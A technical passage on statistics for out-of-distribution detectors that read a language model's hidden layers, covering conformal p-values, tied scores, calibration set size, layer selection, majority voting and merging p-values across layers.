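Gupta and colleagues don't define a score for questions whose answers never change. For a single layer, the builder can leave these questions out of the calibration set or give them a score below all the others. Both choices keep the false alarm rate at or below ε if the detector also lets through new inputs whose answers never change. But leaving them out reduces the detector's power. Suppose there are 1,000 calibration questions and 56% of the answers change, as at layer 22 of EYE-LLaMA. If 19 calibration scores are at least as large as a new input's score, its p-value is 20/561 = 0.036 when the builder leaves those questions out and 20/1,001 = 0.020 when they stay in with the lowest score.

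### Breaking ties at random

Laxhammar and Falkman's older detector handles ties with a random number. If G calibration scores are larger than the new score and E are equal to it, the smoothed p-value is

p = (G + τ(E + 1)) / (n + 1),

where the detector draws τ uniformly between 0 and 1 for each new input.

For in-distribution inputs, this p-value is exactly uniform, so the false alarm rate is exactly ε. If k of the n + 1 scores share one value and g scores are larger, the new input is one of the k with probability k/(n + 1). When it is, its p-value is uniformly distributed between g/(n + 1) and (g + k)/(n + 1), an interval of length k/(n + 1). The p-value therefore falls in each such interval with probability equal to the interval's length.

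In the example with 30 top-scoring calibration questions, a new input with the top score now gets a random p-value between 0 and 0.31. The detector flags it at ε = 0.05 with probability 0.05/0.31, or about 16%. This improves on never flagging it, but the detector flags legitimate top-scoring questions just as often, because they have the same score. The same question can also pass on one run and be flagged on another.

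Kaur and colleagues got essentially the same results with and without smoothing. They had assumed no ties, and their score, a sum of prediction errors, should rarely produce any. Whether to smooth matters much more with a coarse score like dropout tolerance.

A finer score is usually a better way to deal with ties than a random number. Switching off one neuron at a time would give up to 30 distinct values, but it would require up to 30 extra answers per layer instead of six. Ranking inputs by dropout tolerance and breaking ties by Mahalanobis distance takes less computation. The combined ranking is itself a score, so the proof still applies if the builder fixes it before calibration. Unlike a random number, this tie-breaker keeps decisions repeatable and may carry some information about the input.

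### What one calibration set gives

The bound of ε on the false alarm rate holds only on average over calibration sets, so an operator who uses a single set needs to know how far the rate for that set can exceed ε.

If the scores are continuous, the detector flags an input when it outscores the ℓ-th largest calibration score. With independent calibration inputs, the true false alarm rates at the n calibration scores behave like n sorted uniform random numbers, as they do for raw-score thresholds. The detector's rate is the ℓ-th smallest of them, which is why it follows the Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution. Its mean is ℓ/(n + 1) and its variance is

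ℓ(n + 1 − ℓ) / ((n + 1)²(n + 2)).

For ε = 0.05:

| Calibration inputs | ℓ | Average false alarm rate | Standard deviation, in percentage points | Chance that the true rate exceeds 7.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 | 5.0% | 4.8 | 23% |
| 100 | 5 | 5.0% | 2.1 | 12% |
| 300 | 15 | 5.0% | 1.3 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% | 0.7 | Below 0.1% |

A test calibrated on 19 inputs is valid, but its actual false alarm rate could easily be 1% or 10%. Quadrupling the calibration set roughly halves the spread of that rate. Bates and colleagues note that the spread relative to the level ε is roughly proportional to 1/√(nε), where n is the number of calibration inputs. A level of 0.01 therefore needs about five times as many calibration inputs as a level of 0.05 for the same relative accuracy.

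Laxhammar and Falkman describe their older detector as having a "well-calibrated false alarm rate", meaning that the share of normal examples it flags stays close to ε over time. They are describing a different setting, where normal examples keep joining the stored collection. Laxhammar, in *Anomaly Detection*, likewise ties the property to online use. As the collection grows, chance variation in the first few examples averages out. This doesn't happen in a detector whose calibration set stays fixed after launch, so its long-run false alarm rate settles at a single value drawn from the Beta distribution.

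### Making the guarantee hold for the set in hand

An operator who will only use one level can correct for this luck by running the test at a stricter level. Angelopoulos and colleagues choose the stricter level from the Beta distribution, so that the actual false alarm rate exceeds the target with probability at most δ. With 1,000 calibration inputs, a target of 5% and δ = 0.1, the operator flags inputs with p ≤ 0.041. With 100 calibration inputs, the cut-off falls to about 0.02.

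The guarantee for the calibration-conditional p-values of Bates and colleagues holds at every level at once. Their method replaces an ordinary p-value of i/(n + 1) with bᵢ, the same limit that bounds the false alarm rate at raw-score thresholds. The operator can change the level later, or pass the p-values to a procedure that uses many of them together, without a new correction.

Both corrections need independent calibration inputs. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that exchangeability alone doesn't guarantee that the distribution of the calibration scores approaches the true distribution as the number of scores grows.

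The table shows how much the corrections reduce power for a target false alarm rate of 5% and δ = 0.1. The power figures are for the invented layers A and B, where OOD inputs score two standard deviations higher on average. They are calculated as if the false alarm rate equals its average.

| Calibration inputs | Rule | Calibration scores that may match or exceed a flagged input's score | Average false alarm rate | Power |
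|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Ordinary p-value | At most 4 | 5.0% | 64% |
| 100 | One stricter level | At most 1 | 2.0% | 48% |
| 100 | Simes-adjusted p-value | 0 | 1.0% | 37% |
| 1,000 | Ordinary p-value | At most 49 | 5.0% | 64% |
| 1,000 | One stricter level | At most 40 | 4.1% | 60% |
| 1,000 | Simes-adjusted p-value | At most 32 | 3.3% | 56% |

With 100 calibration inputs, the stronger guarantee greatly reduces the detector's power, and covering every level reduces it more than covering one. With 1,000, the loss of power is acceptable for both corrections. An operator with only 100 calibration inputs would probably benefit more from collecting more of them than from deliberating over which correction to use.

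The adjustment also raises the smallest p-value the detector can produce. With 1,000 calibration inputs and δ = 0.1, the Simes version raises it from 0.001 to 0.0046. To flag anything at ε = 0.01, the operator then needs about 460 calibration inputs instead of 99.

### Power has no guarantee

None of these results guarantees a minimum power. Without ties, the average p-value of OOD inputs is about 1 − AUROC, because both are computed by comparing OOD scores with in-distribution scores. At an AUROC of 0.9, the average p-value is about 0.1 for OOD inputs and about 0.5 for in-distribution inputs.

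A valid test can still fail to detect out-of-distribution inputs. Li and colleagues split the intents in a set of banking requests into 38 supported and 39 unsupported ones, and scored the requests with LLaMA 2. The maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.47. Conformal p-values built on that score would be valid, but they would be slightly larger on average for unsupported requests than for supported ones. Calibration can't fix this, because it preserves the score's ranking of inputs, apart from creating ties.

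The score also determines which kinds of anomaly the detector can catch. Laxhammar and Falkman give the example of a ship that follows a normal route except on one short stretch. A score that compares whole routes misses the deviation because it averages over the entire route. They propose a score that slides a window along the route and keeps the most unusual stretch. A language model detector that averages activations over all tokens could have the same weakness when a long ordinary message contains a short out-of-domain request. Taking the highest score over windows of tokens might help, and the calibration procedure would not change as long as the calibration inputs were scored the same way.

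### Some groups can have more false alarms than others

The guarantee covers in-distribution inputs taken together, so a low false alarm rate for most of them can hide a high one for a minority. Multiple-choice questions are a plausible example for the dropout score, since Gupta and colleagues found that their answers change after fewer neurons. Suppose one legitimate request in ten is multiple-choice. If the detector flags 32% of those and 2% of the rest, the overall rate is

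0.1 × 32% + 0.9 × 2% = 5%.

The test's overall false-alarm rate exactly matches the chosen level, but the test still rejects almost a third of requests from users who ask multiple-choice questions. The same could happen to people who write in a second language, or to anyone else whose wording is uncommon in the calibration set.

Angelopoulos and colleagues describe how to limit the false alarm rate in each group that the builder defines in advance. The detector compares each new input only with calibration inputs from its own group, so the rank argument applies within each group and each group's false alarm rate is at most ε. The detector must be able to identify the group from the input itself, as it can with multiple-choice questions.

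Each group then needs its own calibration set. At ε = 0.01, each group needs at least 99 calibration inputs, so ten groups need at least 990. If a group has none, its p-values are always 1 and the detector never flags anything in it. Power can also fall in groups that do have calibration inputs. For example, if multiple-choice questions have high scores, giving them a separate calibration set raises the threshold that an OOD multiple-choice question has to pass.

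The groups can't be made arbitrarily fine. If the bound had to hold separately for every possible text, the detector could flag any given text with probability at most ε over the draw of the calibration set. That limit would also apply to the OOD texts it is supposed to catch, so its power could never exceed ε.

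## Choosing which layer to use

The false alarm guarantee holds at any layer, as long as the builder picks the layer without looking at the calibration scores. Power can differ a lot between layers. Gupta and colleagues separated COVID-19 questions from eye questions with an AUROC of 0.77 using p-values from layer 7 of EYE-LLaMA, but only 0.56 using layer 22. For MentaLLaMA, the same two layers gave 0.93 and 0.74.

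### The best layer changes with the task

Most detectors for text read the last layer or the model's outputs. Darrin, Staerman and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*, tested that habit on text classifiers built from six models of the BERT family, which are much smaller than LLaMA 2. They paired in-distribution datasets with OOD ones, about 180 pairs in four languages, and computed three scores at every layer:

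- the Mahalanobis distance,
- the cosine similarity to the closest training example, with the sign reversed,
- a depth score, which projects the training examples onto many random directions and averages the share that lies on the emptier side of the new input. The share is near one half in the middle of the training data and near zero at its edge.

For a classifier of film reviews, the AUROC of each score varied widely across layers, the pattern depended on the OOD dataset, and the last layer was rarely the best. A longer preprint of the study, *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023), adds a comparison with an oracle that always knows the best layer. The average AUROCs were:

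| Score | Logits | Last layer | Best layer (oracle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Depth | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

The last layer is a bad choice for the depth score. For the Mahalanobis distance, an oracle that picks the best layer after seeing the OOD test data raises AUROC by only 0.03. Part of that gain is luck, because the oracle takes the highest of a dozen or more noisy AUROCs.

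Other studies also found that the best layer varies. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found hidden layers of a small image classifier that consistently beat the logits, which Darrin and colleagues had noted usually work best in computer vision. Different kinds of shift showed up most strongly at different layers. In *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026), Vellore and Jha searched over layers for each model and dataset when building conformal classifiers, and often got the best results from intermediate ones. In the related task of hallucination detection, *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the best layer was always an intermediate one, but its position varied substantially across datasets and models.

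Someone building a detector with no other information should therefore probably start with a layer near the middle of the model. In a model with 32 layers, that still leaves perhaps a dozen candidates.

### One score from all the layers

Darrin and colleagues avoid the choice by combining the layers' scores without any OOD examples:

1. Compute the chosen score for the new input at every layer, separately for each class.
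2. Do the same for the training examples.
3. For each class, treat the new input's scores across the layers as a single point, and measure how unusual that point is among the points of the training examples in that class.
4. Take the smallest of the resulting numbers over the classes.
5. Flag the input if that number exceeds a threshold.

Step 3 can use any anomaly detection algorithm. An isolation forest, for example, cuts the data at random and counts the cuts needed to separate a point from the rest, because unusual points need few cuts.

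With Mahalanobis distances, an isolation forest reached an average AUROC of 0.94, close to the oracle's 0.95. A plain average of the distances reached only 0.74, well below the last layer alone. Averaging raw scores lets the layers with the largest numbers dominate, which may explain the drop. The best combination used cosine similarity at each layer and the depth score in step 3, and reached 0.99, above the oracle's 0.97. It can beat the oracle because the oracle uses only one layer.

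Darrin and colleagues set the threshold on training examples, so their detector has no guarantee on its false alarm rate. A builder can easily fix this by using a fresh calibration set to turn the combined raw score into a valid conformal p-value. The main uncertainty is whether the gains carry over to large models that write free text, where there are no class labels and the activation vectors are much longer.

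### Three rules for selecting a single layer

A builder can choose a single layer in several ways, but not all of them preserve the guarantee. The table assumes a level of ε = 0.05.

| Rule | False alarm rate | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the layer in advance | At most 5% | A good guess |
| Choose it on development data, then calibrate on fresh inputs | At most 5% | Extra data |
| Take the smallest p-value over three layers for each input | Up to 15% | Nothing extra |

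Choosing the layer in advance is valid because it fixes the score before calibration. A guess at the best layer can come from published results or from a smaller model. Li and colleagues found that, for the same kind of OOD input, the best layer's relative depth stayed about the same across Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

Choosing the layer on development data is valid for the same reason. Development data are inputs set aside for design decisions, and they can include OOD examples.

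The guarantee fails if the builder uses the calibration set for both jobs. Suppose the builder calibrates a threshold at every layer and keeps the layer that catches the most known OOD examples. This favours layers whose thresholds came out low by chance, and a low threshold causes more false alarms. Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024), in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, describe the same problem for prediction sets, which are sets of possible answers that should contain the true one with a stated probability. They quote a bound on the damage for independent data. With K candidates and n calibration inputs, the error rate exceeds its target by at most

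[√(½ ln 2K) + 1/3 − (1 − ε)/√n] / √n.

The argument behind the bound requires only that each layer's observed score distribution be close to its true one, so it also applies to false alarms. For 32 layers, 1,000 calibration inputs and a target of 5%, the false alarm rate could be as high as 10.5%. With 10,000 inputs, the limit falls to 6.8%. These are worst cases, and the actual rate often exceeds the target by less.

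Splitting the data removes the problem but leaves fewer inputs for calibration. Liang and colleagues avoid the split by including the new data point in the selection and treating it the same way as the calibration points. A detector using this method would have to repeat the layer selection for every new input.

### Why the smallest p-value is not valid

It is tempting to let each input choose its own layer. The detector computes a p-value at each of K layers and flags the input if the smallest is at most ε. Each p-value is valid by itself, but the detector now has K chances to raise a false alarm. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so

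P(smallest p ≤ ε) ≤ P(p₁ ≤ ε) + … + P(p_K ≤ ε) ≤ Kε.

For three layers and ε = 0.05, the result depends on how the layers' false alarms overlap:

- If all three layers flag the same in-distribution inputs, the rate is 5%.
- If the layers are independent, an in-distribution input passes all three with probability 0.95³ = 0.857, so the rate is 14.3%.
- If no in-distribution input is ever flagged at two layers, the three rates add up to 15%.

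Independent false alarms are therefore almost as bad as the worst case. In a real model each layer builds on the one before, so the false alarms probably overlap and the rate is probably between 5% and 14.3%, though this isn't guaranteed. If false alarms were independent across all 32 layers of LLaMA 2, they would flag 81% of legitimate inputs.

One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by K. Another is to calibrate the smallest p-value itself. The builder splits the calibration set in two and uses the first half to compute a p-value at each layer. The smallest of these serves as a raw score, with lower values more unusual, and the second half calibrates it. For prediction sets, *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) develops a similar method that picks a predictor separately for each input and then recalibrates using ranks.

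With three independent layers and plenty of data, the recalibrated detector flags an input when its smallest p-value is at most about 0.017. To see how this threshold affects power, suppose that all scores are normally distributed and that a certain kind of OOD input raises the score by two standard deviations at one layer and has no effect at the other two.

| Detector at a false alarm rate of 5% | Power |
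|---|---|
| One fixed layer, the right one | 64% |
| One fixed layer, a wrong one | 5% |
| Smallest p-value, recalibrated | 47% |

In this example, fixing a layer gives more power on average only if the builder picks the right one more than about 71% of the time.

### Choosing the layer with known OOD examples

Li and colleagues built SCOPE around the rule of choosing on development data and calibrating on fresh inputs. It works as follows:

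1. They divide the in-distribution data into development, calibration and test parts, in the 70/10/20 split described earlier. They also collect OOD examples from a development source, and use 70% of them for fitting and 30% for comparing layers.
2. At each layer ℓ, they fit a linear readout, which is a logistic regression that separates in-distribution from OOD examples. If z(x) is the list of activations at the last token, the score is S(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−w·z(x) − b)), where the weights w and the constant b come from the fit.
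3. They compute the AUROC of each layer's score on the development data and keep the layer with the highest one.
4. They set the threshold at the 1 − ε quantile of the scores of M calibration inputs.
5. They test the finished detector on OOD inputs that played no part in the earlier steps.

(A further component tests whether a stream of requests triggers more flags than the calibration would predict.)

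This threshold keeps the average false alarm rate at or below ε + 1/(M + 1). As with any percentile threshold, a small correction removes the 1/(M + 1) term.

In step 3, SCOPE compares layers using the same in-distribution inputs it used to fit the readouts. A readout with 4,096 weights can fit a few thousand inputs almost perfectly, so many layers may look excellent on the development data. This can reduce power but does not affect validity. Holding back some in-distribution inputs for the comparison would make the choice more reliable.

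Li and colleagues compared the linear readout with standard scores on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Each cell shows the AUROC, followed by FPR@95 as a percentage.

| Score | Film reviews | Newsgroups | CLINC banking | CLINC travel | Banking77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.64 / 94% | 0.80 / 67% | 0.89 / 50% | 0.91 / 41% | 0.47 / 97% |
| Energy | 0.56 / 98% | 0.71 / 70% | 0.89 / 56% | 0.92 / 49% | 0.42 / 100% |
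| Cosine | 1.00 / 3% | 0.87 / 70% | 0.53 / 96% | 0.64 / 97% | 0.42 / 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 1.00 / 0% | 1.00 / 0% | 0.80 / 96% | 0.86 / 75% | 0.67 / 83% |
| Linear readout | 1.00 / 0% | 0.99 / 0% | 1.00 / 0% | 1.00 / 0% | 0.96 / 18% |

CLINC and Banking77 are collections of short customer requests sorted by intent. The cosine and energy results for Banking77 match to four decimal places in the original, which suggests a copying error.

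The linear readout outperforms the other four scores in almost every case, but the comparison is uneven because the readout is trained on OOD examples and the other scores use none. The readout also uses a selected layer, while Li and colleagues describe the standard methods as using the final layer or the outputs. The table doesn't show how much each difference contributes to the readout's advantage.

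A simpler variant also uses OOD examples and a selected layer, but scores inputs only by how far they lie along the line from the in-distribution average to the OOD average. Its AUROC was 0.80 on CLINC banking and 0.70 on Banking77, about the same as the Mahalanobis distance. So selecting a layer isn't enough on these harder tests, and most of the improvement seems to come from fitting a full linear boundary to OOD examples.

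After calibration at ε = 0.05, the readout caught 94% of OOD inputs on Banking77 and all of them on the other four datasets. The false alarm rate was between 1.1% and 4.5% on four of the five datasets and 8.6% on CLINC banking. The bound allows 8.6% for a single calibration set because it limits only the average across calibration sets.

### Good ranking, no detections

Real OOD inputs may differ from the development examples. Li and colleagues checked what happens then in the newsgroup test mentioned earlier. They chose the layer using TREC, a set of short factual questions, and then tested on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs written for language-inference tasks. They applied several scores to the same selected layer, with these results over five random splits of the data:

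| Score | AUROC | Power at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.84 ± 0.02 | 0% |
| Distance from the main directions of variation | 0.81 ± 0.04 | 0% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.80 ± 0.05 | 0% |
| Linear readout | 0.75 ± 0.19 | 40% ± 26 |

All three distance scores ranked MNLI inputs above most newsgroup posts, but none of the MNLI inputs were caught. The threshold depends on the most unusual 5% of legitimate inputs, in this case newsgroup posts. These posts vary a lot, and a plausible explanation is that the strangest lie further from the centre than any ordinary English sentence.

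The Mahalanobis score could help detect the MNLI inputs, but only at false alarm rates that few operators would accept. An AUROC of 0.84 means that these inputs scored, on average, at the 84th percentile of newsgroup posts, and none scored above roughly the 95th. At ε = 0.30, the detector would flag every input above the 70th percentile. If it flagged a share f of the MNLI inputs, their average percentile could be at most 0.95f + 0.70(1 − f), so it would have caught at least 56% of them.

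The linear readout's power varied greatly between splits, so an operator who built it once could have got a much better or much worse detector than average.

The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.9997 on newsgroup posts in the main comparison and 0.84 here. The OOD inputs in the main comparison are unnamed, but they were probably easier to recognise than MNLI. A different layer or model could also have contributed to the gap.

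This test is also a reason for caution in selecting layers by AUROC. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, criticise the usual metrics for taking little account of the threshold. A builder can instead choose the layer with the highest power at the intended ε on the development data, without affecting the guarantee. Estimating power at a small ε takes more in-distribution development inputs than estimating AUROC, because only the top few percent of their scores determine the threshold. Neither criterion helps much if the development OOD examples are unlike the ones that arrive later.

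### Two results for Banking77

The linear readout's AUROC on Banking77 is 0.96 in Li and colleagues' main comparison but 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, in their later analysis of different scores. The later analysis uses 38 intents as in-distribution and the other 39 as OOD. Li and colleagues don't explain why the two AUROCs differ.

The Mahalanobis distance, which doesn't learn from OOD examples, had nearly the same AUROC in both cases (0.67 and 0.70). A harder set of test inputs or a weaker model would probably have lowered this AUROC too, so the readout's drop seems to come from the OOD examples used to fit it. If the readout had learned to tell banking requests from newsgroup posts, for instance, it would not have learned to separate one banking intent from another, and we would expect an AUROC near 0.5.

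The paper's description of the data doesn't fit this explanation well. It lists the development examples for the later test as coming from the OOD side of Banking77, which should have made the task easier. A mix-up is possible, because Li and colleagues did use newsgroup posts as the development source in a neighbouring test with the same in-distribution requests. The later analysis also doesn't identify its language model, which may matter in some way that the Mahalanobis distance doesn't reveal.

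At ε = 0.05, the readout caught 94% of unsupported banking requests in one evaluation but only 4% in the other, where flagging inputs at random would have caught 5%. Anyone who trains a readout on OOD examples should therefore test it on a kind of OOD input that was absent from the training examples.

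## Majority voting across layers

A detector that takes the smallest p-value raises too many false alarms because a single layer is enough to flag an input. A majority-vote detector tests each of K layers at level ε and flags the input only when more than half of them flag it. Gupta and colleagues use this rule as a baseline with layers 7, 15 and 22, so at least two of the three must flag an input. They describe the rule as having no guarantee on false alarms.

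The majority vote has a guarantee at level 1.5ε, not ε. A builder can bring that down to ε by testing each layer at a lower level.

### A bound on the vote's false alarms

Let K be the number of layers, which is odd, and let N be the number of them that flag an in-distribution input. Each layer flags it with probability at most ε, so the expected value of N is at most Kε. This bound holds even if the layers' errors are dependent, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

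The vote raises a false alarm when N is at least (K + 1)/2. By Markov's inequality, a count with an average of at most Kε reaches m with probability at most Kε/m. Therefore

P(false alarm) ≤ Kε / ((K + 1)/2) = 2Kε/(K + 1).

The bound is 1.5ε for three layers, or 7.5% at ε = 0.05. At the same ε, it is 8.3% for five layers and 9.7% for 31, and it never reaches 2ε. *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote* (Gasparin and Ramdas, 2024) gives this argument for prediction sets, where leaving the true value out of a set corresponds to flagging an in-distribution input.

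With an even number of layers, the bound depends on how ties are treated. If a tied vote lets the input through, the bound is 2Kε/(K + 2), which equals ε for two layers. If a tie counts as a flag, the bound is 2ε, and conformal tests can come close to it. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an example in which two tests share a calibration set and the second uses the first one's score with the sign reversed. One test flags the highest scores and the other flags the lowest, so together they flag nearly 2ε of in-distribution inputs.

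Like the single-layer guarantee, this bound holds on average over calibration sets. To get a bound for the specific calibration set in hand, the builder can apply the adjustment from Bates and colleagues at each of three layers, using δ/3 instead of δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, all three adjustments then hold, and the Markov argument applies to that calibration set.

### When the vote reaches its bound

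For three layers, nothing smaller than 1.5ε would always be correct. Suppose that three rare kinds of legitimate question each make up 2.5% of an eye model's traffic:

- Multiple-choice questions get the highest scores at layers 7 and 15.
- Very long questions get the highest scores at layers 7 and 22.
- Questions in a second language get the highest scores at layers 15 and 22.

With a large calibration set and ε = 0.05, each layer flags two of these kinds and nothing else, so its false alarm rate is 5%, as intended. But every one of these questions gets two votes, so the detector rejects all three kinds, or 7.5% of legitimate traffic. In general, the worst case occurs when each pair of layers raises false alarms together with probability ε/2 and no two pairs do so on the same input.

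Other patterns give very different results:

| How the three layers' false alarms overlap | False alarm rate of the vote at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| No two layers flag the same input | 0% |
| The layers err independently | 0.7% |
| All three layers flag the same inputs | 5% |
| Exactly two layers flag each affected input | 7.5% |

If the three tests are independent, the figure is 3ε² − 2ε³, the probability that at least two of them err. Running the whole vote on held-out in-distribution inputs can show which row applies, but testing the layers one at a time can't, because each layer has a false alarm rate of 5% in every row.

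In Gasparin and Ramdas's experiments, the majority vote's error rate stayed below the bound. When they merged 20 conformal prediction sets, each with a 5% error rate, the vote missed the true value 3% of the time. With four prediction algorithms on data from people with Parkinson's disease, it missed 4.9% of the time. These results only suggest that the worst case is uncommon, and because they come from regression problems, they provide little evidence about the layers of a language model.

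### Restoring the level

To guarantee a false alarm rate of at most ε with three layers, the builder tests each layer at 2ε/3, which makes the bound 1.5 × 2ε/3 = ε. At ε = 0.05, each layer flags an input when its p-value is at most 0.033.

The detector can apply the same rule using a single p-value. At least two of three p-values are at or below 2ε/3 exactly when their median is, so the detector can multiply the median by 1.5 and compare the result with ε. For example, p-values of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40 give 1.5 × 0.03 = 0.045, so the detector flags the input at ε = 0.05.

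Majority voting across layers is a case of a rule that Rüger proved in 1978. *Combining p-values via averaging* (Vovk and Wang, 2018) states that multiplying the k-th smallest of K valid p-values by K/k gives a valid p-value. *Exact grid-free confidence-region computation from dependent p-value functions under arbitrary dependence* (Lin, 2026) shows that, for any k, requiring k votes at level kε/K gives the same decisions as comparing this combined p-value with ε.

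A simpler fix is to test every layer at ε/2, whatever the number of layers. *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (2025) does the equivalent for prediction sets. With three layers and ε = 5%, this is stricter than necessary, because it tests each layer at 2.5% when 3.3% would be enough.

The correction requires more calibration data, because each layer must be able to produce smaller p-values. The minimum rises from 19 calibration inputs to 29 at ε = 0.05, and from 99 to 149 at ε = 0.01.

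The second concerns scores with many ties, such as dropout tolerance. If more than about 3.3% of calibration questions share the top score at a layer, that layer cannot flag any input at the corrected level. The detector then flags an input only if both other layers flag it. If two layers have this problem, the detector never flags any input.

The correction doesn't change an AUROC measured by varying ε. In a three-layer vote, varying ε ranks inputs by their median p-value, and the correction multiplies every median by 1.5, which leaves that ranking unchanged.

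### Any layer or all layers

Rüger's rule also covers detectors that require one vote or a unanimous one. For three layers and ε = 0.05:

| Votes required | Bound if each layer is tested at 5% | Corrected level per layer | Merged p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one layer | 15% | 1.7% | 3 × smallest |
| Two layers | 7.5% | 3.3% | 1.5 × median |
| All three layers | 5% | 5% | Largest |

The first row is the Bonferroni correction. The last row needs no correction, because the three layers can't all flag an input more often than any one of them does.

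The unanimous rule is a poor choice despite its guarantee. *Admissible ways of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (Vovk, Wang and Wang, 2020) points out that using the first p-value alone is always at least as good. A detector that uses only layer 7 flags every input that all three layers flag, and it has the same guarantee.

The other two rules have no such replacement. Vovk and colleagues prove that no merging function flags everything these rules flag and more, apart from a technical change for p-values of exactly zero, which conformal p-values never are. A more powerful rule therefore has to miss some of the inputs that the vote catches, or rely on an assumption about how the layers depend on each other.

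### How much power the correction costs

The corrected vote protects against the worst case, so its actual false alarm rate is often far below ε. Lin measured this rate with 20 dependent tests and a target of 5%. In the first three rows below, the test statistics are normally distributed with the stated correlation. In the last row, the p-values are conformal and come from 20 random splits of the same data.

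| Dependence | Error rate, any one of 20 | Error rate, at least 10 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation 0.1 | 4.9% | 0.0% |
| Correlation 0.5 | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| Correlation 0.9 | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| Conformal p-values | 0.5% | 2.4% |

The vote's error rate is less than half the permitted rate in every row. The rule that needs only one vote has an error rate close to 5% when the tests are nearly independent, and well below 5% when they give mostly the same results.

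Assumptions about how the layers' p-values depend on each other would allow a looser level for each layer. *Type I error rate control for testing many hypotheses* (2010) reports that van de Wiel and colleagues proved the correction to the median unnecessary when the p-values have an underlying Gaussian dependence. *Multiple testing under negative dependence* (2022) covers tests that err together no more often than independent tests. Its formula would allow each of three layers to be tested at 12.9% instead of 3.3%. A language model's layers probably err together more often than independent tests, so that assumption is hard to defend.

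The builder can recover power more safely by recalibrating the median p-value on fresh in-distribution inputs, a method that also works for the smallest p-value. The false alarm rate is then at most ε even if the original p-values aren't valid. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the corresponding result for prediction sets.

Gasparin and Ramdas describe a randomized rule that, applied to a detector, flags an input with probability equal to the share of layers that flag it. If one layer of three flags the input, the detector flags it with probability one third. Its false alarm rate is the average of the layers' rates, so it is at most ε without any correction. Its power is the average of the layers' powers, the same as picking one layer at random for each input.

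The next table compares these rules in an invented example with three layers, normally distributed scores and ε = 0.05. OOD inputs raise the score by two standard deviations at every layer that reacts to them. The three layers' scores are always identical in the middle column and vary independently in the other two. We assume the recalibrated vote has plenty of data.

| Rule | Power if all layers react independently | Power if all layers give the same score | Power if only one layer reacts |
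|---|---|---|---|
| Any one layer, corrected | 83% | 45% | 47% |
| Two of three, corrected | 60% | 57% | 4% |
| All three | 26% | 64% | 0.2% |
| Two of three, recalibrated | 91% | 64% | 21% |
| One layer picked at random | 64% | 64% | 25% |

In this example, the corrected vote has less power than a randomly picked layer in all three columns. It does better with stronger signals. If the layers' scores are independent and OOD inputs raise each one by three standard deviations, the corrected vote catches 96% of those inputs and a single layer catches 91%. Recalibration makes a large difference when the layers carry separate information, because each layer can then have a false-positive rate of about 13.5% while the vote's rate stays at 5%. A builder with enough calibration data to split should recalibrate the vote rather than use the worst-case correction.

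### When two layers overrule strong evidence

A vote records only whether each p-value is above or below the cut-off. Suppose there are 9,999 calibration inputs, and two questions get these p-values:

| | Layer 7 | Layer 15 | Layer 22 | 1.5 × median | Decision at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 0.0001 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.09 | Let through |
| Question B | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.045 | Flagged |

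Question A scores higher at layer 7 than all 9,999 calibration inputs. At most 3 in 10,000 legitimate inputs would score that high at any of the three layers, yet the detector lets the question through because it misses the cut-off at the other two. The detector flags question B on only moderate evidence at two layers. The uncorrected vote makes the same two decisions.

Making layer 7's p-value for question A smaller would still leave the median at 0.06. This is a serious weakness if some kinds of OOD input show up at only one depth, and that possibility is the main reason to read several layers.

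A vote loses more useful information below the cut-off, where it gives 0.0001 and 0.03 the same weight, than above it. Vovk and colleagues show that, among rules where doubling every p-value doubles the merged one, the best rules also ignore differences between p-values larger than ε.

The Bonferroni correction would flag question A, with a merged p-value of 0.0003, but not question B, with 0.09. Hommel's rule, from 1983, doesn't require choosing the number of votes in advance. It computes Rüger's p-value for every k, takes the smallest, and multiplies it by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, which is 11/6 for three layers. The result is 0.00055 for question A, which the detector flags, and 0.0825 for question B, which passes because the factor of 11/6 raises its p-value from 0.045.

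## Merging the layers into one valid p-value

Unlike a majority vote, a merging function can use how small each layer's p-value is. Gupta and colleagues average the p-values from layers 7, 15 and 22 and double the result. Doubling keeps the false alarm rate at or below ε however the layers depend on each other, but it reduces power. A builder who has every calibration input's score at every layer can avoid that loss of power by first combining each input's scores across layers, then calibrating the combined score.

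### Why a plain average is not valid

Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, so a question that looks unusual at layer 15 will often look unusual at layer 22. Because the layers' p-values depend on each other, we can't use methods designed for independent p-values. Fisher's method, for example, multiplies the p-values and checks whether the product is smaller than independent p-values would usually give. If three layers always gave the same p-value, Fisher's method at ε = 0.05 would flag every input with a p-value below about 0.123, so its false alarm rate would be about 12.3% rather than 5%.

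A plain average looks safer, because it is never below the smallest p-value. But some kinds of dependence break it too. Suppose that one legitimate question in ten gets p-values like these, and that every other legitimate question has p-values above 0.1 at all three layers:

| Layer 7 | Layer 15 | Layer 22 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
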